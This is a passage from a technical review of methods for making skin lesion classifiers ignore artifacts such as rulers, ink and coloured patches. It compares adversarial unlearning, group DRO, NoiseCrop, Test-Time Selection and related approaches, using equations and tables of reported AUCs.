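Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, used a confusion loss instead, which compares the artifact head's output with a uniform guess:

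L(confusion) = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Here n is the number of possible answers and p is the probability of each. For two answers, the loss is 1.204 when the head gives one of them a probability of 90% and 0.693 when it gives each 50%. Gradient reversal rewards the extractor for making the head wrong, but if the head is wrong about every ruler, flipping its answers recovers the labels perfectly. The confusion loss rewards only uncertainty. Because this loss opposes the artifact head's own training, training alternates between the head and the extractor. The head first learns to find the artifact in the current features, and the extractor then changes those features to reduce the diagnosis loss plus a weighted confusion loss.

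Kim and colleagues tested a hybrid of the confusion loss and gradient reversal on photographs of pets. They trained networks on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. The hybrid reached 89.4% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for ordinary training, 85.3% for the confusion loss, 83.6% for gradient reversal alone and 90.3% for their own full method.

### The cost when artifact and diagnosis are correlated

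A pet's brightness is unrelated to its species, so a network can unlearn brightness without losing useful information. Kim and colleagues found smaller gains when they trained networks to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities and unlearn age. They suggested that removing age was no longer purely beneficial because age and gender were related. Rulers and melanomas are related in the same way, so unlearning rulers may not be purely beneficial either.

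Suppose a training set has 1,000 lesions. Of the 200 with a ruler, 80 are malignant, and of the 800 without one, 120 are malignant. Rulers therefore appear beside 40% of the malignant lesions but only 15% of the benign ones. Even if a network used only the lesion, its features would predict rulers better than chance. The extractor can reduce the artifact head's predictions to chance only by making malignant and benign lesions harder to tell apart.

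In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on the error of classifiers whose decisions are statistically independent of a given attribute. They studied attributes such as race and gender, but the result holds for any yes-or-no label. If a classifier's decisions are independent of whether an image contains a ruler, its error rate on images with rulers plus its error rate on images without them is at least the difference between the malignancy rates of the two groups.

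Independence means that the classifier flags the same share of lesions, r, in both groups. If a share p of a group is malignant, flagging a share r misclassifies at least |p − r| of the group. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |0.40 − r| + |0.15 − r|, which is never less than 0.25. For example, a classifier that flags 20% of each group misses at least 40 of the 80 melanomas beside rulers and raises at least 40 false alarms among the lesions without rulers.

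Rulers and malignant lesions are equally common in this example, so the correlation between them is also 0.25. With the same proportions, the minimum would be about 14 percentage points for the correlation of 0.142 in an ordinary split of ISIC 2019, and about 35 points for the correlation of 0.352 in the most extreme trap training set.

The minimum applies only to images in which the correlation holds. At a clinic where rulers have no connection with malignancy, the difference between the rates is zero, and a classifier can be both accurate and independent of rulers. Unlearning can help considerably in that situation. Alvi and colleagues trained a gender classifier on young women and older men, and unlearning age raised its accuracy on a balanced test set from 70% to 86%. But skin lesion classifiers are trained on the correlated images, where even an ideal classifier that uses only the lesion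 does not meet the goal of independence.

Developers usually give the artifact terms a small weight and accept partial unlearning. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) worked out which combinations of accuracy and invariance are achievable, and showed that several existing algorithms fall short of the best ones. This is some reason to think that existing methods lose more accuracy or invariance than they have to.

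A better goal might be to make the features independent of the artifact within each diagnosis. In the example, the features could then differ between melanomas and nevi but not between melanomas with and without a ruler, so the ideal lesion classifier would meet the goal. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) recommends this conditional version when the label causes the features, and warns that choosing the wrong version may discard more information than necessary or fail to produce the desired invariance. The recommendation seems to apply to skin images, because disease causes a lesion's appearance. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) also used labels similar to artifact labels to enforce conditional independences, which it derived from a causal diagram. The two main skin lesion studies used the simpler,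 unconditional goal.

### A failing artifact head is weak evidence

Low accuracy in the artifact head does not prove that the features no longer contain the artifact. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that, under simplifying assumptions including fixed input features and linear classifiers, the head can be equally accurate on two sets of features when only one of them still contains the artifact. That set can also separate the main classes by a wider margin, so training may select it.

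Kumar and colleagues tested adversarial unlearning on text. One classifier had to decide whether a sentence contradicted another, in data where words such as "no" and "never" were more common in contradictions. Unlearning reduced the classifier's reliance on those words, but a substantial amount remained. On two sets of Twitter messages, with gender and race as the labels to unlearn, it made no significant difference. Most worryingly, unlearning made a classifier that had not relied on negation words start using them.

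Text classifiers differ from skin lesion classifiers, but the argument applies to any artifact correlated with the diagnosis. It is a good reason to judge unlearning by paired images or trap sets, as both skin studies did, rather than by the artifact head's score.

### Seven artifact heads

Bissoto and colleagues applied Learning Not to Learn to skin lesions in 2020. They gave one network seven artifact heads, one for each hand-labelled artifact, and trained it on their trap set. For the first 100 passes through the data, they trained only the extractor and the diagnosis head. For another 100, they trained the artifact heads as well, with those heads' error signals reversed and multiplied by 0.3.

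The table gives average AUCs over five splits of the data. No training images came from the Atlas.

| Network | Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inceptionv4 | Ordinary | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| ResNet152 | Unlearning | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Only the two ResNet18 rows make a fair comparison. Unlearning raised the AUC by 0.067 on the trap test and by 0.038 on the dermoscopic Atlas images, both more than the usual variation between splits. The gain on the clinical images, 0.024, was no larger than the unlearned network's standard deviation between splits (also 0.024).

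Bissoto and colleagues highlighted a larger gain on the clinical images, from 0.634 to 0.701, but this compares an ordinary Inceptionv4 with a ResNet152 trained with unlearning. They reported no ordinary ResNet152, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from unlearning. The choice of network matters, since the ordinary ResNet18 beat the ordinary Inceptionv4 on these images.

An AUC of 0.514 on the trap test is barely better than guessing. The network may still have been using artifacts that cancelled out what it had learned about the lesion. Averaged backgrounds, a cruder method, had raised the same network's AUC to 0.624. On the dermoscopic Atlas images, unlearning did better, with 0.760 against 0.705 for averaged backgrounds. Unlearning keeps the surrounding skin and doesn't depend on lesion outlines, which may explain its advantage there.

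The trap test may also understate the effect of unlearning. Relying on coloured patches still raises a network's score, so one that successfully unlearned them would score lower.

The network's design may also have limited the method. The extractor was the first half of the ResNet, and the diagnosis head contained the second half, while each artifact head was a single linear layer. The diagnosis head could therefore recover artifact information that the artifact heads missed. Bissoto and colleagues tried deeper artifact heads, a later split between extractor and heads, and the larger ISIC 2019 set with automatic artifact labels. None of these changes improved the results, and they concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem.

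### Ink and rulers one at a time

In 2022 Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei objected that the seven-head experiment had never tested each head separately. One or two harmful heads could have lowered the whole network's performance, or the heads could have interfered with one another. The experiment had also used only one unlearning method. They tested Learning Not to Learn, Turning a Blind Eye and the hybrid on ink and rulers separately. Their extractor was a full convolutional network and both heads were single layers, so the diagnosis head no longer had an advantage over the artifact head.

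They wanted to reproduce the effect of ink on the commercial network in the Heidelberg study but had no access to that network or its training data, so they planted a strong shortcut in 35,574 ISIC images from 2017 and 2020. For the ink experiment, they removed every benign image with ink and added 20 randomly altered duplicates of each inked melanoma. For the ruler experiment, they removed every benign image with a ruler and added 18 such duplicates of each melanoma with a ruler.

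The test images were the Heidelberg pairs, and the researchers made ruler versions by pasting rulers onto the plain images. They trained an EfficientNet-B3 network six times for each condition, with these average AUCs:

| Training | Ink experiment: plain images | Ink experiment: inked images | Ruler experiment: plain images | Ruler experiment: images with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
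| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

This is the best direct evidence that unlearning reduces reliance on an artifact. Adding ink lowered AUC by 0.088 for the ordinary network and by 0.034 for the best unlearned network. Adding rulers lowered it by 0.168 with ordinary training and by 0.041 with the hybrid. The best method in each test removed roughly three fifths of the drop from ink and three quarters of the drop from rulers, but some reliance remained in every case. Learning Not to Learn scored highest on ink, but its lead over the hybrid is well within the variation between runs, so the hybrid looks like the safest choice of the three.

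AUC can miss a shift in all the scores, so accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 is a useful check. On images with rulers, the ordinary network's accuracy was 68.2%, worse than the 82.3% from calling every lesion benign. The hybrid reached 89.9%, about 6 points below its accuracy on plain images. On images with ink, Turning a Blind Eye improved the AUC slightly but not the accuracy, which was 83.6% compared with 85.3% for ordinary training.

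These results show that unlearning can weaken one strong, planted shortcut. They are less informative about ordinary training data, where many weak cues may act together. The plain lesions were also so easy to classify that the test could hardly have detected whether the networks had lost medical evidence. And the researchers tested each network only on the artifact it had unlearned, so they would have missed a shift from ink to rulers, or from rulers to dark corners.

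That last gap weakens their objection to the seven-head design, because the risk of such a shift is a good reason for unlearning several artifacts at once. Still, the 2020 experiment couldn't show which heads helped, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei found that adding a second head often made their own networks worse. Nobody seems to have added the seven heads one at a time and measured reliance on every artifact after each step, which would settle the matter.

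### External images, compared like for like

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also trained networks on the ISIC images without the planted shortcuts and tested them on other image sets. They had networks unlearn the type of camera as well as ink and rulers. ISIC told them that an image's dimensions indicate well which camera took it, so they used as labels the eight most common sizes, which cover 98% of the images. They then cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions, so a network could identify the camera only from subtler traces.

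The table gives AUCs for ResNeXt-101, the network they chose for most of these tests.

| What the network unlearned | Method | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical | Asan, clinical | MClass, dermoscopic | MClass, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary training | 0.819 | 0.616 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.744 |
| Rulers | Learning Not to Learn | 0.818 | 0.616 | 0.705 | 0.849 | 0.759 |
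| Rulers | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.813 | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.865 | 0.846 |
| Rulers | Hybrid | 0.818 | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.886 | 0.882 |
| Ink | Learning Not to Learn | 0.737 | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Ink | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.788 | 0.658 | 0.768 | 0.889 | 0.851 |
| Ink | Hybrid | 0.758 | 0.583 | 0.679 | 0.819 | 0.774 |
| Camera type | Learning Not to Learn | 0.776 | 0.597 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.778 |
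| Camera type | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.817 | 0.674 | 0.857 | 0.908 | 0.768 |
| Camera type | Hybrid | 0.784 | 0.650 | 0.785 | 0.818 | 0.807 |

The first row is the right baseline for all the others. Compared with it, unlearning rulers with the hybrid slightly lowered the AUC on the Asan images, from 0.768 to 0.760. A summary table in the paper's main text makes unlearning look far more effective because it lists the unlearned ResNeXt-101 networks beside an ordinary EfficientNet-B3. The EfficientNet-B3 scored only 0.477 on the Asan images, so the same result looks like a gain of 0.283.

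Compared with the correct baseline, the hybrid raised both MClass scores and left the Asan score and both Atlas scores about the same. When the other two methods were used to unlearn rulers, they lowered the Asan score by 0.063 and 0.089. Across the whole table, unlearning raised 19 of the 45 scores, lowered 24 and left 2 unchanged. All nine unlearned networks did worse than the ordinary one on the dermoscopic Atlas images, though sometimes by very little, and better on the clinical MClass images.

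The improvement on MClass is somewhat uncertain, because each half of the set has only 20 malignant images. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 on such a set has a standard error of about 0.07. Scores also vary between training runs. The paper's two sets of scores for what appears to be the same network, trained to unlearn camera type with Learning Not to Learn, differ by up to 0.028. Most of the smaller differences in the table are therefore probably noise.

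### Unlearning the camera

Unlearning camera type with Turning a Blind Eye raised the score on the Asan images from 0.768 to 0.857. This is one of the largest gains, and it comes from a bigger set of images. Across five network designs, the same method raised 18 of 25 scores, but with ResNet-101 it lowered all five, including a drop on Asan from 0.704 to 0.617. The hybrid raised 16 of 25 scores, and Learning Not to Learn raised only 10.

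Camera type is an attractive label to unlearn because it might cover the unlabelled traces of equipment that Bissoto and colleagues suspected, without anyone having to list them. But the camera also helps to identify the clinic and therefore its mix of diagnoses, so unlearning camera type has the same drawback as unlearning other labels correlated with diagnosis.

It is less clear that the gain came from unlearning the camera. A companion study, *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022), applied the same methods to skin tone. Its first experiment used 4,316 clinical images of tumours, with skin type labelled by humans on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. When models were trained on the two lightest types, the hybrid raised AUC from 0.872 to 0.883 on types 3 and 4 and from 0.835 to 0.853 on types 5 and 6.

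The ISIC images have no skin tone labels, so a program estimated skin tone from the lightest of eight small squares near the edges of each picture. On images that people had labelled, its estimates were within one point of the human label only 61% of the time. It also labelled implausibly many ISIC images as the darkest type, perhaps because of dim lighting. Even so, unlearning these labels with Turning a Blind Eye improved all five external scores for ResNeXt-101. For example, the score rose from 0.616 to 0.707 on the clinical Atlas images and from 0.768 to 0.809 on Asan.

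*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) compared several automatic methods of this kind and found that the choice of method changed the results of fairness tests on the same model. The labels may therefore have captured lighting as much as skin tone. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei wrote that further work should confirm whether the gains came from removing the intended bias.

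The two studies together give a reason to doubt that the gain comes from unlearning artifacts. On the clinical Atlas images, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC from 0.616 to 0.658 with ink as the target, 0.667 with rulers, 0.674 with camera type and 0.707 with estimated skin tone. All four cues may have been misleading the network, but since such different targets all helped, the extra training loss might also make a network more robust whichever label is used. Unlearning a randomly assigned label would be a simple control. If that helped as much, the gain would have little to do with artifacts.

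### Unlearning combined with rebalancing

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) is a relevant comparison, although it used no skin images. Müller and Berens tested an adversarial classifier with gradient reversal on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They arranged the training images so that a shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of them, then reversed the link in one of the test sets, much as a trap set does. They also tested rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations of shortcut and diagnosis until the two are no longer correlated.

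| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The adversarial method improved the AUC on all three reversed tests. On X-rays, where the shortcut was the patient's sex, it recovered less than half as much as rebalancing did, and its advantage over ordinary training shrank when the correlation exceeded 90%. A separate classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the model's features with 69% accuracy, down from 85% with ordinary training but well above the 50% expected from guessing. For the retinal scans, the accuracy of predicting the shortcut fell only from 84% to 76%.

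Rebalancing the training images removes the correlation that causes the conflict in adversarial training. Features that predict the diagnosis then no longer predict the artifact, so the network can unlearn the artifact without damaging the diagnosis. Adding rebalancing to the adversarial method lowered the 69% for X-rays to 61% and kept performance stable up to a correlation of 98%, though rebalancing alone gave a better AUC. For skin lesions, this would mean repeating images such as melanomas without rulers and benign lesions with them. It can't work for coloured patches, because the ISIC sets contain no malignant images with patches to repeat.

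## Training on artifact groups and selecting features at test time

Developers who rebalance a training set decide in advance how often to repeat rare images, such as melanomas without rulers. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the same kind of groups, but during training it gives more weight to whichever group the network currently performs worst on. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues applied group DRO to skin lesion artifacts and combined it with a method for hiding artifacts in the test images. The combination worked well on a trap set, but its results on images from other sources were uneven.

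### Minimising the loss of the worst group

The loss of an image measures how far the network's prediction is from the correct diagnosis. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all n images, while group DRO minimises the largest of the group averages:

Ordinary training: minimise (1/n) × Σ loss

Group DRO: minimise the maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss in group g

Here n_g is the number of images in group g. Suppose half the lesions in a training set are malignant, and rulers appear beside 80% of the malignant lesions and 20% of the benign ones. One classifier uses only the presence or absence of a ruler. It assigns 80% probability to malignant if there is a ruler and 80% to benign if there isn't. Its loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the favored diagnosis is correct and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it is wrong. Another classifier uses only the lesion and has an average loss of 0.55 in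 every group.

| Group | Share of images | Loss, ruler classifier | Loss, lesion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 40% | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 10% | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Benign, ruler | 10% | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Benign, no ruler | 40% | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Average over all images | | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Worst group | | 1.61 | 0.55 |

Ordinary training would select the ruler classifier because its average loss is lower, but group DRO would select the lesion classifier. A classifier that relies on a shortcut does poorly on groups where the artifact and diagnosis don't match, and group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, however few images it contains.

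Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to train such a network. During training, the program multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to those weights. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.22 and 1.61, one step with η = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.465 and 0.535. The group with the higher loss keeps gaining weight until its loss is no longer the largest.

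Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training images, because every group then has a loss near zero and no worst group is left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. When a much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ordinary training.

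Small groups are the easiest to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, a group of 25 images gets an extra 0.4 and a group of 2,500 gets 0.04. On three non-medical tasks, group DRO with this adjustment had higher worst-group accuracy than rebalancing, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

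### Groups built from seven artifacts

Bissoto and colleagues defined a group as a diagnosis plus an exact combination of artifacts, for example "malignant, with hair and a ruler but no other artifacts". Seven artifacts give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and two diagnoses make 256 possible groups. Just over 90 of these contained any training images. The training set had 12,360 images from ISIC 2019, so the groups with images averaged fewer than 140 each. Classifiers labeled the artifacts, so some images were probably in the wrong group.

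Such fine groups should make it harder for a network to shift its reliance from one artifact to another. If the developers grouped images only by ruler and diagnosis, a network could switch from rulers to dark corners and still have a fairly low average loss in each group. With the finer groups, it would have a high loss in any group where relying on dark corners led to the wrong diagnosis.

Group DRO is weaker, though, when a group has no images. If no malignant training images contain coloured patches, it can't directly penalise a network for following the rule "patch means benign".

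### Hiding the background at test time

Bissoto and colleagues trained the network on whole images and then edited only the test images, using a procedure they called NoiseCrop:

1. Take an outline of the lesion, hand-drawn if there is one and otherwise from a segmentation model.
2. Stretch the outline over any dents, so that it roughly covers the whole lesion.
3. Replace every pixel outside it with a random colour.
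4. Crop to the lesion and enlarge it as far as the frame allows, without distorting its shape.

Like masking, NoiseCrop hides the skin and artifacts around the lesion but not hair or ink on it. It also removes most of the information about the lesion's size.

The table gives AUCs on the hardest trap test, where rulers, dark corners and hair correlate with the diagnosis in the opposite direction from training.

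| Training | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 0.58 |
| Representation self-challenging | Unchanged | 0.59 |
| Group DRO | Unchanged | 0.68 |
| Ordinary | NoiseCrop | Above 0.72 |
| Group DRO | NoiseCrop | 0.74 |

Representation self-challenging needs no artifact labels. At each training step it switches off the features that currently contribute most to the prediction, which forces the network to learn others. It made almost no difference here, perhaps because the next most useful features also came from artifacts.

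Group DRO raised the AUC by 0.10 on unchanged images, which is good evidence that it reduced reliance on artifacts. Other settings might have given a better result. Bissoto and colleagues chose the settings on validation images with the same biases as the training set, as a developer would have to. When they used information from the test distribution, the AUC reached 0.77.

The trap test can't show which artifacts the network stopped using, or rule out a shift to coloured patches.

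Repeated trap tests may also be less independent than they look. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the five trap sets published for ISIC 2018 have similar biases and share many images, although their creators presented them as having different levels of bias. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the 2022 experiments, because they used new splits of ISIC 2019 with an adjustable bias factor.

### Lesion features that artifacts had outvoted

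The most informative row of the table is the ordinary network tested with NoiseCrop. Its AUC rose from 0.58 to above 0.72 without retraining, so it must already have learned features that help to recognise melanoma. On unchanged images, misleading evidence from artifacts outweighed those features.

This matters because the low score had another plausible explanation. Some researchers had argued that an easy shortcut stops a network from learning anything harder, since the shortcut already brings the training loss close to zero. If that were the full explanation, hiding the artifacts would leave the network with little to use, and its score would stay near 0.5.

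Some of the gain may come from NoiseCrop enlarging the lesion, since Mahbod and colleagues found in their cropping experiments that scale alone can change AUC by about 0.05. But the 2023 experiment by Bissoto and colleagues supports the same conclusion without any change of scale, because networks trained with coloured squares still diagnosed well without them.

Combining Group DRO with NoiseCrop added less than 0.02 to the score from NoiseCrop alone, so the two methods seem to remove much of the same harm. NoiseCrop, which hides artifacts from the trained network, worked better on this test than Group DRO, which reduces their influence during training.

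### Test-Time Selection

NoiseCrop needs a full outline of every lesion and discards all the surrounding skin. In 2023, Bissoto and colleagues introduced Test-Time Selection, which leaves the image unchanged and needs only a few clicks. A person marks some points on the lesion and an equal number on artifacts, or on the background if they can't identify any artifacts.

The method acts on the network's last layer of features. This layer consists of many channels, each of which is a coarse map showing where in the picture a certain pattern appears. The program enlarges the maps to the size of the picture, reads their values at the marked points and gives each channel c a score:

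S_c = α × Σ f_c(lesion points) − (1 − α) × Σ f_c(artifact points)

Here f_c is the channel's value at a point, and α sets how much the lesion points count. For each image, the program keeps the 10% of channels with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero before the final layer makes its prediction.

Suppose α is 0.2 and someone marks one point on the lesion and one on a ruler. A channel with a value of 3.0 on the lesion and 0.5 on the ruler scores 0.2 × 3.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A channel with 4.0 on the lesion and 2.0 on the ruler scores −0.8. The second channel responds more strongly to the lesion, but the program ranks it lower because it also responds more strongly to the ruler.

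Bissoto and colleagues tested this on ordinarily trained networks, again with the hardest trap sets. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Points marked | Second half of the points placed on | α | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | None | – | – | 0.584 |
| NoiseCrop | Full outline | – | – | 0.727 |
| Test-Time Selection | 2 | Background | 0.4 | 0.682 |
| Test-Time Selection | 40 | Background | 0.4 | 0.733 |
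| Test-Time Selection | 100 | Background | 0.4 | 0.739 |
| Test-Time Selection | 2 | Artifacts | 0.4 | 0.696 |
| Test-Time Selection | 2 | Artifacts | 0.2 | 0.722 |
| Test-Time Selection | 40 | Artifacts | 0.2 | 0.750 |

One point on the lesion and one on an artifact were enough to match NoiseCrop, within the variation between runs, and twenty of each did slightly better. This is also stronger evidence that artifacts had outweighed the lesion features, because the program only switched off channels, without enlarging the lesion or hiding any skin. The remaining channels were enough for a much better diagnosis.

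Two existing methods that adapt a network to its test images scored 0.567 and 0.541, no better than ordinary testing. Both rely on statistics from a large batch of similar images, but Bissoto and colleagues supplied one image at a time, as a clinic might.

Test-Time Selection requires someone to mark every picture. Without the marks, the network relies on artifacts again. Bissoto and colleagues marked dark corners, rulers, ink and patches but left out hair, gel bubbles and gel borders, which are hard to capture with a few points. A tint or lighting pattern that covers the whole picture would be even harder to mark this way. Bissoto and colleagues tested the method only on ISIC 2019 trap sets, so its effect on images from other sources is unknown.

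### Four external image sets

Bissoto and colleagues tested Group DRO and NoiseCrop on four sets of images from other sources, using networks trained on ISIC 2019 splits with bias factors from 0 to 1. They published the scores as curves averaged over ten runs and described them as very noisy.

- PH2 (dermoscopic): group DRO alone beat ordinary training at every bias factor. Adding NoiseCrop brought the score below that of ordinary training.
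- PAD-UFES-20 (clinical): group DRO with NoiseCrop beat ordinary training consistently. This was the only set on which NoiseCrop helped.
- Interactive Atlas, clinical images: group DRO alone helped when the training data were strongly biased. NoiseCrop lowered the score.
- Interactive Atlas, dermoscopic images: group DRO brought no gain, and NoiseCrop lowered the score. Ordinary training did best even when the training data were strongly biased.

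Bissoto and colleagues attributed this pattern to the artifacts in each dataset. PH2 shares dark corners with the training images and PAD-UFES-20 shares ink, while the Atlas has few dark corners and different rulers. They concluded that the networks had learned to ignore the known artifacts but not to rely more on clinical features in general. In their workshop slides, they likewise claimed better robustness only to "known biases".

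The explanation fits the data, but the four datasets also differ in cameras and patients, so the results can't establish it. The lack of a gain on the Atlas is also not strong evidence against debiasing. If ordinary training already teaches a network useful lesion features, and the Atlas contains few of the artifacts seen in training that could outweigh them, then ignoring those artifacts would do little to improve the network's performance there.

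Bissoto and colleagues moved toward this view in their 2023 work on small shifts, treating the external sets as equivalent to squares in new colours, which had barely affected their networks. However, this view doesn't explain why ordinary training did better on the dermoscopic Atlas images. Perhaps group DRO gave too much weight to very small groups and lost some accuracy on typical lesions.

### Why NoiseCrop lowered most external scores

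NoiseCrop produced the best result on the trap test but performed poorly on three of the four external sets, possibly because the random background was unfamiliar. The network had never seen a lesion surrounded by coloured noise, and the noise may have disturbed its features.

Bissoto and colleagues considered this unlikely in 2022, because the same noise had not prevented NoiseCrop from doing well on ISIC 2019. They thought it more plausible that the backgrounds of the external images contained other, unlabelled shortcuts that still worked there. NoiseCrop would have removed these too, so the higher scores on unedited images would have been too optimistic.

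Their argument against blaming the noise is weak, though. On the hardest trap test, hiding the misleading artifacts helps so much that it could outweigh considerable damage from the noise. On an external set with fewer misleading artifacts, the same damage would lower the score. By 2023, Bissoto and colleagues had changed their position. They wrote that NoiseCrop discards relevant information in the healthy skin and creates a distribution shift of its own, and they suggested that this shift was why Test-Time Selection beat NoiseCrop at every level of bias.

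Both explanations could be partly right, and inaccurate lesion outlines may also have contributed. Training a network on images with noise backgrounds would help distinguish between the two explanations. If its external scores were still low, unfamiliar noise could not be the main cause.

### Prompts for artifact groups

In *EPVT*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. They sorted the ISIC 2019 training images into five groups (dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers and clean) and gave each group a prompt, which is a block of numbers that the network learns during training and processes alongside the image.

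Each group's prompt is the product, entry by entry, of a block shared by all groups and a simple pattern specific to the group:

prompt_g = shared prompt ⊙ (u_g × v_gᵀ)

The shared block stores what is useful for every group, and u_g and v_g, two short lists of numbers, adjust it for group g. For each new image, a small extra network estimates which mixture of the five prompts suits it, so nobody has to label its artifacts. During training, the program also blends pairs of images from different groups, because many images contain several artifacts and don't fit into one group.

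The table gives AUCs on the four external sets used in 2022. All the methods used the same transformer, so the comparison is fair. The adversarial method uses gradient reversal to unlearn the artifact group labels.

| Training | PH2 | PAD-UFES-20 | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.812 | 0.716 |
| Group DRO | 0.846 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.729 |
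| Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.731 |
| EPVT | 0.919 | 0.867 | 0.837 | 0.740 |

Group DRO differed from ordinary training by less than 0.02 on every set, about as much as scores varied between runs. EPVT improved all four scores, most of all on PH2 and PAD-UFES-20, the sets that share dark corners and ink with the training images. This pattern agrees with the 2022 explanation. EPVT beat ordinary training by 9.4 percentage points on the hardest trap test but did worse when the bias factor was 0 or 0.3, as expected of a network that relies less on shortcuts.

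It is less clear that the artifact groups produced the improvement. When Yan and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, the prompts and the network that mixes them raised the average AUC over the four sets by less than 0.01. Blending images added about 0.02, and the shared prompt another 0.016. Blending is commonly used to reduce memorisation, so it might have helped without any artifact labels. Blending random pairs during ordinary training would have been a useful control.

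### Finding groups without artifact labels

All these training methods depend on someone knowing which artifacts to label. Bissoto and colleagues argued in 2023 that nobody can label every subtle correlation in a collection of images. Several researchers have therefore tried to find the groups automatically.

In *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the five artifact groups with clusters. Early in training, they clustered the images by features from the transformer's first layers. These features mostly reflect colour and general appearance, so the clusters could capture a camera's style even if no one had labelled it. The researchers reported results comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of methods with labelled groups.

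Coloured patches are a good test of automatic grouping because networks separate them easily. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on ISIC images and clustered its features within each diagnosis. The clusters separated benign lesions with and without patches almost perfectly. In 70% of runs, they also revealed an unlabelled group made up mostly of benign lesions that had needed a biopsy. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patch images, and 0.875 when the only benign lesions included were those that had needed a biopsy.

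Clustering therefore helped expose an inflated score, but training on the groups did not improve diagnosis. With the true patch labels, group DRO lowered the overall AUC from 0.957 to 0.933 and left the patch-free AUC almost unchanged at 0.923. Given that about 48% of the benign images had patches, these figures imply that the AUC for telling patched benign images from malignant lesions fell from roughly 0.995 to roughly 0.944. The network apparently lost some of the advantage it gained from patches without becoming better at recognising lesions.

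*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from comparing ordinary training with eight methods for handling groups, including group DRO and the paper's own. Ordinary training had a patch-free AUC of 0.922, and none of the eight exceeded 0.924.

Their own method builds a tree that sends images the network classifies correctly to an "easy" branch for their diagnosis and the rest to a "hard" branch with its own classifier. The easy benign branch received 99.7% of the benign images with patches, and saliency maps suggested that it used the patch. The hard benign branch received 47.3% of the benign images without patches, and its saliency maps concentrated on the lesion.

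This can help a developer see what kind of evidence the network used, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. The prediction comes from the branch with the highest score, so a patch beside a melanoma could still activate the easy benign branch. The test set had no malignant images with patches, so it couldn't be used to measure how often this would happen.

### Testing on malignant lesions with patches

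Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, created the missing group by pasting patches beside malignant lesions. They then measured each method's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. Group DRO and one version of last-layer retraining need examples of every group, so they also trained these two methods on artificial images of this kind.

| Method | Malignant images with patches in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
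|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 86.9% | 34.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.7% | 59.0% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by group | Yes | 87.4% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by diagnosis only | No | 74.1% | 48.8% |
| PruSC | No | 86.1% | 75.1% |

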